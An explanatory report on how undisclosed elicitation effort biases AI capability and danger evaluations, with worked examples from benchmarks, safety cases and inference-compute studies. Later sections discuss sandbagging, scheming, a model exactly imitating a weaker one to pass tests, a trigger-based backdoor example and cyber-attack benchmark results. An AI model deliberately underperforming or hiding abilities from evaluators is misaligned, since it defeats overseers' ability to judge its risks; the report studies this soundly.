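# Undisclosed elicitation effort as a source of bias in AI capability and risk findings

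## What elicitation effort is and why a test result depends on it

Elicitation is the work people do to bring out a finished AI model's abilities, such as rewording the prompt, supplying tools, allowing more computing power, or training the model a little further. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do, and its result depends on both the model and the elicitation. Published results often do not describe the elicitation. Readers then cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or too little elicitation, and the model may look less capable, or less dangerous, than it is.

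Suppose a tester gives a model only the text of a hard programming problem and marks its first answer. The tester then gives the same model the same problem with twenty tries, a command line, and software that lets it run and repair its program. The second score will usually be higher, even though the model is the same.

For example, in September 2026 ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two different setups. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In the first setup, Astra used the minimal interface that ARC Prize gives to every company's models, and carried forward only the notes it selected. In the second, an adapter for OpenAI's models preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the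 history of play when it grew long. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the minimal interface and 99.9% with the adapter. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize treats these scores as answers to two separate questions, which are how models compare through the same plain interface and how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. That seems right, but it means that every score depends on how someone chose to run the model as well as on the model's ability, and the score is hard to interpret without knowing what they chose.

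### Effort and the elicitation gap

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes such experiments as attempts to unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on how well elicitation methods work, cites numerous cases in which people drew unsuspected abilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release. Elicitation effort is the amount of work testers put into drawing out such abilities: the methods they tried, the staff time they spent, the computing power they allowed per attempt, and the number of attempts.

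The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and the score a specified actor could reach with the same model. The gap depends on the actor because, as the AI Security Institute observes, malicious users vary in their skill at elicitation, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in their access to computing power. If the 62.7% is the recorded score, the gap is 37.2 percentage points for an actor who can use OpenAI's adapter and zero for one limited to the plain interface.

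Some developers have written the same idea into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades those policies partly on whether the elicitation in a developer's tests matches the efforts of potential attackers. One policy scored 75% on this criterion because it tied elicitation to the resources of the actors in each threat scenario. The reviewers wanted more detail about those resources, without which an outsider cannot say how large a gap to expect.

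### The ingredients of effort

Elicitation has many components. Together they can improve a model's performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training, according to research cited by the AI Security Institute.

The prompt is the cheapest ingredient. A tester can ask for the bare answer to a physics problem, or can tell the model to break the problem into parts first. Models also differ in the formats they handle well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators, warns that a prompt which suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one. (The network joins nine countries and the European Union.)

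Tools are programs that a model can use, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web search. A model that makes a mistake in a long multiplication may get it right if it can write two lines of code instead. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third arrangement that let it write and run programs. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra built a maze solver, then added one module for combat and another for moving patrols. ARC Prize advises reading results from this arrangement as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

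A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns to work on a task. A simple scaffold shows the model the error message from the program it has just written, prompts it for a correction, and repeats until the program runs. A more elaborate one has several copies of the model criticise each other's work. Many people use "harness" to mean much the same thing, as ARC Prize does for its two arrangements.

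The reasoning setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. With the plain interface, Astra scored 35.2% at "none", 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at the maximum, so more reasoning did not always raise the score. With OpenAI's adapter, the setting hardly mattered, since all six scores lay between 96.7% and 99.9%. The setting's effect depends on the scaffold, so readers learn little from a report that gives the setting but omits the scaffold.

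The token budget is the maximum amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Testers also measure inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, in tokens. A model that checks every step may use up a small budget before it gives an answer. The tester then records a failure, even though the model might have succeeded with a larger budget.

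The number of attempts matters for a reason that simple arithmetic can show. Testers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a task at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is about 65%. The rise is usually smaller on a mixed set of tasks, because the model fails some tasks every time. Outside the test, a person who makes ten attempts benefits from a success only if they can recognise it. That is easy for a program that either runs or crashes, but may take an expert for a laboratory procedure.

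Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A tester who suspects that a model is better at chemistry than its test results indicate might train it on a few hundred worked solutions and then test it on new problems. This takes more work than rewording a prompt. It is most relevant where an attacker could do the same, for instance after downloading or stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

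Safeguards are refusal training, filters and other measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. A refusal can look exactly like an inability in a table of scores, so testers who want to measure a dangerous ability often use a version of the model without safeguards. The developer Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It reported in its model report (the document a developer publishes with a model, also called a model card or system card) that refusals tended to lower results on several of its tests for chemical and biological weapons. It therefore took several of those scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual safeguards. That version also occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

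The last ingredient is staff time. Much of it goes to finding and fixing spurious failures, which have little to do with the model's ability and which a modest repair would remove. For example, the test software may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may put a correct answer in the wrong format or wait for a confirmation that nobody will give. These problems don't show up in an average score, so somebody has to read the transcripts. The company that hosts a model may also serve it in a degraded form, and the International Network cautions that this can be hard for evaluators to detect from overall results.

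OpenAI's staff did this kind of reading in July 2026, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the plain interface. The interface discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. It is debatable whether the original failures were spurious, because OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and ARC Prize deliberately chose a generic interface to make comparisons between companies fair.

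### Low, unreported and unequal effort

Three separate faults can arise from all this, and people easily confuse them.

Elicitation effort is too low when testers did less than their question required. One prompt and one attempt per task may be enough to check that a new version of a model has not got worse, but they are far from enough to find out what a well-funded group could do with it. Similarly, ARC Prize's plain interface works well for comparing models under the same conditions but poorly for finding the most that Sol could do.

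Elicitation effort is unreported when readers cannot find out what the testers did, though the testers may have done it well. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without naming the harness. There is nothing wrong with the score, but a reader who stops there cannot know that the same model scored 62.7% under other conditions, although ARC Prize published both figures on launch day. Academic papers often have the same problem. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited the literature on language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. They write that a claim about ability without its elicitation setup is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

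Effort is unequal when two models' scores are compared but testers worked harder on one model than on the other. The most widely shared comparison after Astra's launch set its 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that Astra's score was obtained with OpenAI's adapter and Sol's with the plain interface, and acknowledged that her own outlet, The Next Web, had printed the two side by side. With the plain interface for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which reduces Astra's lead from 92 points to a still very large 55.

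Low elicitation effort pushes a score down, and unequal effort can bias a comparison in either direction. Scores also tend to overstate what a model can do when testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they later report. So if a report doesn't describe the elicitation effort, the reader can't judge whether the model is stronger or weaker than its score suggests.

This report is mainly about unreported effort, because it hides both low effort and unequal effort. If a developer states that its staff made one attempt per task without tools, the test is still poor, but readers can see that the effort was low and discount the score. If two reports both state their token budgets, readers can see whether a comparison is fair.

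### Who relies on the results

Developers use capability evaluations to decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the process that their safety plans usually follow for risks from future models. Staff first list the ways an AI system could cause harm. They then identify precursor abilities, which would appear before the dangerous ones, and design stand-in tasks for them. Next they try to get the model to do those tasks, a step called elicitation. If the model ever succeeds, they halt development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place. If they don't try hard enough, the model may fail at tasks it could have done, and they won't halt.

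Governments rely on the results too. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation in its own testing, which supports the UK government's understanding of AI risks. Scientific panels that advise governments are in a weaker position because they mostly have to rely on what others have published. Gringras and Salahshoor use an invented example to show how a finding can reach such readers without its test conditions. Researchers test a small, cheap model on clinical diagnosis with no reasoning, tools or web search, and their abstract concludes that language models fail at the task. A newspaper then runs a headline about AI in general, and the claim ends up in clinical and policy documents.

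The results that matter most for safety are often rule-out claims, which are claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it scored below a set threshold. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic determined that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, which a model crosses if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic based the determination on automated tests and expert judgement, and named weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and a tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model, in part because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. If testers had underestimated Mythos 5.1, the error could therefore carry over to Opus 5.5.

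AI safety researchers call the formal version an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, will probably rely on it. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), the argument requires that the model fail the stand-in tasks even after fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning be a reliable way of bringing the ability out. It also requires testers to be about as good as users, and as the AI systems themselves, at finding routes to harm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) sets a stricter condition for misuse, that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. This is extremely hard in practice, particularly once a model's weights are public or leaked, because attackers then have essentially the same access as the testers.

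## What a low score can and cannot show when the effort is unknown

A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the testers tried harder to elicit it.

### The gap as an inequality

Let S(e) be the score that testers record at elicitation effort e. Let C be the best score that a stated actor, say a criminal group with two programmers, could reach with the same model. If S(e) is below C, the elicitation gap is

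C − S(e).

Now let T be the threshold for a rule-out claim. The claim is sound only if C lies below T. Nobody observes C directly, so a developer has to start from the recorded score and add an allowance for whatever the testers missed. If G is the largest plausible gap, the developer can make the claim only if

S(e) + G < T.

A score of 30% against a threshold of 60% supports the claim that a model is below the threshold if better elicitation would add 10 points, but not if it would add 35. The size of that gain depends on how much effort the testers have already made. Testers who spent weeks on prompts and scaffolds and saw the score level off have probably left little room for improvement, while testers who asked each question once may have left a great deal. A reader who doesn't know how much effort the testers made can't tell these cases apart, and so can't set an upper limit on the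 gain.

The "largest plausible" gain from better elicitation need not be the largest conceivable one. In the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one participant says that strict guarantees about what future elicitation could bring out seem unattainable, but probabilistic predictions seem feasible. With such predictions, a developer would estimate a range for the model's ability and treat the model differently if the 95% upper bound crossed the threshold.

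The notation simplifies by treating effort as a single quantity, but more work can lower a score. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that solves hard physics problems best by writing simulations. If testers fine-tune it on worked solutions that derive the answer mathematically, it will try simulations less often, and its score may fall. C is therefore the best score across all the methods the actor could try, which may not be the score after the most work.

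### Why a high score needs no such allowance

A rule-in claim, the opposite of a rule-out claim, is that a model has a dangerous ability because it scored at or above a threshold. If S(e) is at least T, and the actor could do what the testers did, then C is at least S(e) and therefore at least T. This conclusion doesn't require knowing G, because more effort might have produced a higher score but could not have undone the success.

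*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* accordingly treats a completed task as conclusive evidence of an ability, at least under the conditions of the test. It finds no comparable evidence that an ability is absent, because nobody has a principled method for telling whether testers have elicited it as well as possible. Reporting e therefore helps the reader estimate G but does not settle it. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers should publish their capability figures as lower bounds, together with the elicitation conditions.

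A low score is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability, and invented numbers can illustrate how much. Suppose a reader initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some dangerous ability. When the ability is present, a thorough test misses it 10% of the time and a cursory test misses it 80% of the time. Neither test produces false positives. After a low score on the thorough test, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 9%. After a low score on the cursory test, it falls only to 44%. If the reader doesn't know which test the developer ran and thinks either equally likely, it falls to 31%. After a high score, the probability is 100% in all three cases. Under these assumptions, not knowing the effort greatly limits what the reader can conclude from a low score but doesn't affect the conclusion from a high one.

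Uncertainty about effort can matter less when a model is far below the threshold. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on how developers should run such tests, recommends setting thresholds with a safety buffer in case the developer under-elicits. For a model that is far from having an ability, the post suggests a strictly easier test, since full, high-quality testing may be a waste of money. Failure on an easy test is more informative, because a model that could do the hard task should pass the easy one even with clumsy prompting. The reader still has to assume that nothing was broken, since a score of 2% may come from a weak model or from a command line that never responded.

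### A worked example with a fictional model

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what model reports should state about chemical and biological tests, and illustrates it with an invented model, Apex 2.7. In one example, the imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level human novices reach, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A score of 60% or more would be some evidence for the skill and would call for further testing. The test is multiple-choice and probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A separate example lists Apex's scores under three setups, and the last column of the table below applies the threshold to them.

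| Setup for the fictional Apex 2.7 | Mean score | 95% confidence interval | Reading against the 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 42.1–52.5% | Strong evidence against the skill |
| Added scaffold | 52.6% | 47.9–57.3% | Strong evidence against the skill |
| Added scaffold, larger budget, best of five answers | 63.7% | 58.9–68.5% | Some evidence for the skill; test further |

If the developer publishes only the first row and omits the setup, a reader would reasonably consider the skill ruled out, because the score is 12.7 points below the threshold. But in the third row, the gap is 16.4 points for any actor who can reproduce that setup. Since 47.3 plus 16.4 is more than 60, the inequality fails. The result changes from strong evidence against the skill to some evidence for it, even though the model is the same.

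The confidence interval does not reveal this. Its upper end in the first row is 52.5%, well below 60%. This kind of interval measures only how much the score would vary if the testers repeated the test with the same setup. If the developer ran the standard test a hundred more times, the interval would narrow around 47.3% and the mistaken conclusion would look firmer. One helpful clue in the fictional report is that Apex's best single run scored 68.8%, after a slight change in how the prompt framed the questions.

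Sampling error is a serious obstacle to ruling out very rare behaviours, even when testers fully disclose their effort. If a model produces no harmful output in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of harmful output is about 3/n, so a tester needs about three million clean attempts to lower the limit to one in a million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that clean results obtained on anything like current budgets cannot certify the absence of harms below a certain rate, and that developers would need other kinds of evidence.

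### Incentives to try harder on some tests than on others

A high score on a well-known coding or reasoning benchmark attracts customers and investors, while a high score on a test of weapons-related ability may require the same developer to add safeguards or delay a release. A developer that followed these incentives would put high effort into the benchmarks it advertises and low effort into its danger tests. Its published scores would then overstate the model's usefulness relative to its dangers.

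The first half of this argument has some formal support. *Leaderboard Incentives* models benchmarking as a game in which a benchmark's designer chooses the rules and several developers then compete. Each developer can raise its observed score by spending resources on improvements specific to the benchmark. The paper proves that current benchmarks produce games without a Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers are spending, at least one of them would gain by changing only its own spending.

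Support for the second half consists mostly of warnings. Balesni and colleagues note in passing that developers may have an incentive to make their systems appear less capable on danger tests. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, add that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the system does badly on, which would lower the score without any change in elicitation.

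Some incentives also favour high scores. *The AI Eval Political Economy* observes that frightening results can be good publicity, since a model that schemes and plans well in a test also looks like progress towards general intelligence. Both kinds of incentive can apply at once, because a developer might gain most from a score that is alarming enough to impress people but too low to trigger costly obligations. The direction of the bias is therefore harder to predict from incentives alone.

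Evidence that effort differs would have to come from comparisons within a single company. One could compare the token budgets, attempts and staff hours that a developer used for its advertised benchmarks with those it used for its danger tests on the same model. Outsiders could also rerun both kinds of test with the same moderate effort. If they regularly beat the developer's scores on danger tests but not on advertised benchmarks, that would be good evidence of unequal effort. An unusual number of danger scores just under the developers' own thresholds would also be good evidence, although chance could easily produce a few. Only the first comparison depends on developers reporting their effort, but without such reports a developer that works equally hard on both kinds of test cannot show it.

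None of this would establish intent. McCaslin and colleagues point out that staff run danger tests under intense time pressure, on commercial release schedules, and a team with three days left may try only one prompt because it has no time for more. Danger tests may also receive less work because fewer people know how to write them, or because the model refuses the questions. Showing intent would require evidence of what people knew and decided, such as a message in which staff agree not to use a stronger setup, or records of higher-scoring runs that the company left out. Volkswagen, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a warning, deliberately manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, but a capability score can be misleading without any deliberate manipulation.

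Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies under-elicit their models and share too little for outsiders to tell how badly. This could be true even of a company whose staff all acted in good faith, and the resulting error in a rule-out claim would be just as large.

### How safety cases deal with the gap

A developer who bases a safety case on a model's inability needs an argument that G is small. *Declare and Justify* asks developers to openly state and justify their assumptions, including the assumption that testers elicited the model's abilities adequately. This gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge, though it does not make the assumption true.

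In a template by Goemans and colleagues, a developer argues that a model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The evidence is the model's poor score on capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. The developer must then defend a separate claim that nobody under-elicited the model.

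The elicitation effort needed to support this second claim depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep revising prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning on a separate development set until spurious failures disappear and further work brings diminishing returns. They also want the developer to document the process and independent reviewers to examine the report and the transcripts of individual runs.

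They also list ways the claim could fail. Other people may discover better techniques and keep them secret, and a state may hold a private database of software flaws that would make better training data than the testers have. For both cases, they propose setting the threshold conservatively. In the terms used above, this lowers T to leave room for a G that nobody can measure. The precaution is sensible, but deciding how far to lower T still requires a judgment about the size of G.

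*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a way to form that view. The developer replaces the real attackers with a "bounding adversary", a test team at least as capable as the people it stands in for. The paper's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model and are probably more skilled. If the team cannot get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either. Judging the elicitation then means comparing labour and skill on the two sides. An outsider can do this only if the developer reports how many people worked on the test, for how long and with what methods.

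The comparison works best while conditions stay fixed, but scaffolds and training methods improve after release. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a team to match the entire machine-learning research community, so it suggests forecasting such improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. That works while the model stays on the developer's secure servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, even if a later test reveals the danger.

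People also disagree about how strong the stand-in should be. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for effort comparable to a motivated bad actor's. It considers greater effort probably too conservative and a poor use of time, but says the right amount is an open question. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* says evaluators must outperform attackers. This stricter rule seems better suited to a claim that a model is safe without safeguards, because only one of many attackers has to find a method the testers missed. A developer who aims only to match attackers should instead add a margin to the threshold.

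All of this assumes that the model is not deliberately underperforming on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood Research therefore distinguishes between elicitation that bounds what human attackers could get out of a model and elicitation that bounds what the model might do by itself once real use brings out behaviour that the test did not. A large red team can address only what attackers could get out of the model.

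Balesni and colleagues deal with the second in their work on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. One premise of their safety cases is "sufficient elicitation", which means that testers must get the model to perform near the limit of its abilities or know how to extrapolate to that limit from its recorded score. They find this hard to verify because the best techniques keep changing and stronger elicitation costs more. The developer must also show that the model was not sandbagging, by arguing that it cannot sandbag, that monitoring would have caught it, or that training has removed the behaviour. Such training usually means fine-tuning the model on examples of excellent performance, which makes it hard for the model to feign incompetence on similar tasks.

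In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a limit on what behavioural evidence alone can show. A model that draws every distinction between inputs that its evaluator draws, and some finer ones, can answer as though it drew only the coarser ones without the evaluator noticing. A model that misses a distinction cannot fake it, because it has to give the same answer to both inputs. Tests can therefore set a lower bound on what a model can tell apart, but not an upper bound. Further elicitation doesn't help if the model's imitation of a weaker one is exact. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues inability from behaviour alone must assume that the model is cooperating. Real concealment may be imperfect, and a sharper evaluator could then still catch it. But for a model that might sandbag, even a complete account of the testers' effort would not put a firm bound on G.

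### When elicitation makes a model look too capable

The argument for rule-in claims depends on the actor being able to do what the testers did. If the testers gave the model help that the actor would not have, S(e) may be higher than C, in which case the score overstates the danger.

In the Apex example, "best of five" means that the testers generate five answers to each question and keep the one with the highest mark. This requires an answer key, which a novice in a laboratory doesn't have. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, blind guessing scores 25% with one answer per question and 76% with the best of five. If the human novices gave one answer per question, their 60% is not a fair comparison for Apex's 63.7%. The last setup also changed both the budget and the number of answers, so a reader can't tell how much of the 11.1-point rise over the scaffold alone came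 from each. The result justifies further testing, as the fictional developer's own rule requires, but it falls well short of establishing that Apex has the skill. A better test would have the model choose among its own five answers before anyone marks them.

A scaffold can also supply the skill that the test is supposed to measure. Riegler and colleagues planted nine security flaws in a program of about 550 lines and built a pipeline to find them. The pipeline combined a very small language model (1.2 billion parameters) with pattern-matching rules, a hand-made collection of inputs likely to crash the program, and a standard tool for detecting memory errors. It found all nine flaws. When the researchers removed the handcrafted parts and ran the same model on the same program, the model triggered none of the flaws. It pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and named the type of flaw correctly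 for only one of them. In the full pipeline, the one discovery credited to the model duplicated a flaw another component had already found.

Whether nine out of nine is an overstatement depends on the question. A company worried about attackers who have the whole pipeline should care about what the pipeline can do, while a government deciding whether to restrict the model should care more about how much the model adds, which was close to nothing here. Riegler and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without the handcrafted parts, so that readers can answer either question.

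The same experiment illustrates tuning on the test items. The researchers revised their pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws and acknowledge that the perfect score largely reflects this process. An early version read the names of the flaws from comments in the program's source code and reported a spurious 100%. Fine-tuning carries a related risk, because it may teach a model a skill it did not have. Redwood Research suggests that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could be trained to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Testers can reduce the risk by training on tasks that differ from the test, but a sandbagging model might then perform well in training and still fail the test on purpose.

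Unreported effort can also mislead readers about high scores, but outsiders are more likely to catch the error. A success leaves a transcript, a scaffold and a set of training examples, and a reviewer with access to them can look for a leaked answer or remove a component and rerun the test. To check a failure, the reviewer would have to think of setups the testers never tried.

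## What happens when models are given more computing power

Inference compute is the easiest part of elicitation effort to study because testers can raise the token budget without changing the model, prompt or tools. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did this across several fields in 2026. The extra tokens made almost no difference on some tests, but took a model from apparent failure to success on others.

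### The experiment of June 2026

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The companies released them between May 2025 and March 2026, so stronger models have since overtaken all six.

The main experiment used five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of repairs to real software, and FrontierMath of expert-level mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many academic fields, and HealthBench uses rubrics written by doctors to grade answers in medical conversations. The researchers used 12 tasks from FrontierMath and 86 to 100 from each of the others. They also reanalysed AISI's cybersecurity data from ten models' attempts at 71 capture-the-flag exercises and five models'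 attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

The researchers raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. They added context compaction, which replaces the older part of a long record with a summary written by the model. This lets the model keep working after the record outgrows what it can read at once. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers in a run instead of one. If the model kept submitting the same answer, a second model ended the run.

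In half of the runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct (on HealthBench, how many points it earned) and ended the run after a fully correct answer. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer was saved. Each model had five runs per task under each condition, for nearly 24,000 runs in total. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

McFadyen and colleagues describe their budgets as one to three orders of magnitude above the published defaults, but that is true only of the lowest defaults. By the study's own conversion, some testers already allow about 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, and the study's 30 million is less than double that.

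### How much the scores rose

The table compares the upper end of the usual published budgets with the study's budget. The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions. The last column shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in tokens, calculated by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
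|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench scores rose almost as fast as FrontierMath scores, while SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench scores barely responded. McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, as having little left to gain from more computing power. The average gains on both seem to support this, but the study added only 37% to the usual budget on TerminalBench.

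On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, too, some models must have gained much more than others, since the study reports average gains of 11.7 ± 11.0 and 11.9 ± 10.4 points. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is between one and two more problems solved. For Humanity's Last Exam, the published limit counts only the text a model writes, while the study also counts the text the model reads. This makes the usual budget look a little smaller than it was, and the gain a little larger.

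The researchers also checked whether each curve of score against tokens had flattened by the end. They called a curve flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. By this test, scores were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, all ten on the capture-the-flag exercises at 50 million, and three of five on The Last Ones at 100 million. FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro gave mixed results. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

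METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, points out in a review of ways to measure ability that one score at a fixed budget is enough when the curve levels off early. The HealthBench curve does level off early, at least with this scaffold. When the curve is still rising, the score is only a lower bound, and anyone with a larger token budget should expect to beat it. The slope at the end of the curve gives a first estimate of how much of the gap G from the last section comes from the budget.

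METR cautions that these curves may overstate the gain from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues took the scores at smaller budgets from the same long runs, but a model that expected to have only one million tokens might have committed to an answer sooner. A person with a day to finish a job likewise plans differently from a person with a week. METR says it is unclear how big this effect is in practice.

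AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary published around the start of July 2026, reports gains that look much larger than those in the table. Scores rise by about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 to 10 million tokens, and by about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks. The software figure starts from a lower budget than the table does. The 22% figure is probably relative growth, since neither FrontierMath nor Humanity's Last Exam gained more than 12 percentage points on average in the June study. A score that rises from 50% to 61% gains 11 percentage points but grows by 22%, so comparing these figures directly with the table's could mislead.

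### Hacking exercises and The Last Ones

Cybersecurity tests have given the most consistent evidence that token budgets matter. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of all the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as unsolved.

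The security company Irregular ran a parallel test on its own private tasks. It set limits of up to 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of a model acting and seeing the result. The newer models again kept improving at high limits, while the older ones gained less. Because the two organisations used different tasks and different kinds of limit, a quirk in one set of tasks is unlikely to explain the pattern. But both tested only cyber tasks, and AISI warns that the samples were too small to estimate exact success rates.

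The Last Ones is a longer test in which the model has to chain together 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 to 100 million tokens. The paper adds that an operator needs no particular technical skill to get this gain, only a larger token budget.

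The 59% is almost certainly relative growth too. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an average of 16 with up to 100 million. Growth of 59% from 9.8 steps gives 15.6, which rounds to 16. A rise of 59 percentage points would mean almost 19 extra steps and an average near 29, but the best single run in the study reached only 22. Opus 4.6 gained about 19 percentage points.

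In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. As of July, no model AISI had tested had completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the institute had capped its runs at 10 million, which is far more than many tests allow, it would have reported that no model could take over the network.

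### What a failure at a fixed budget means

Let K be the number of tokens a model would need to solve a task in a given attempt, and let K be infinite if the attempt would never succeed. When the model succeeds within a budget of B tokens, the tester learns K. When it runs out of tokens, the tester learns only that

K > B.

When a model reaches a limit of B tokens without solving a task, it may have needed slightly more tokens, or a hundred times more, or it may have been unable to solve the task at all. Statisticians call this a censored observation. When a medical trial ends after five years, for example, doctors know that the surviving patients lived at least that long, but not how much longer they will live. Counting every benchmark run that reached the limit as a failure is similar to recording those patients as having died on the last day of the trial.

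A fixed token limit is more likely to cut a model off on tasks that take people longer. AISI looked at 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each one. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person would take. Roughly, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work.

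Suppose a model can solve any task, but needs a million tokens for each hour the task would take a person. It is tested on five tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours, 16 hours and 64 hours. With 2.5 million tokens, the model solves the first two and scores 40%. With 50 million, it solves the first four and scores 80%. Its results at 2.5 million tokens are the same as those of a model that cannot do any task that takes a person more than an hour.

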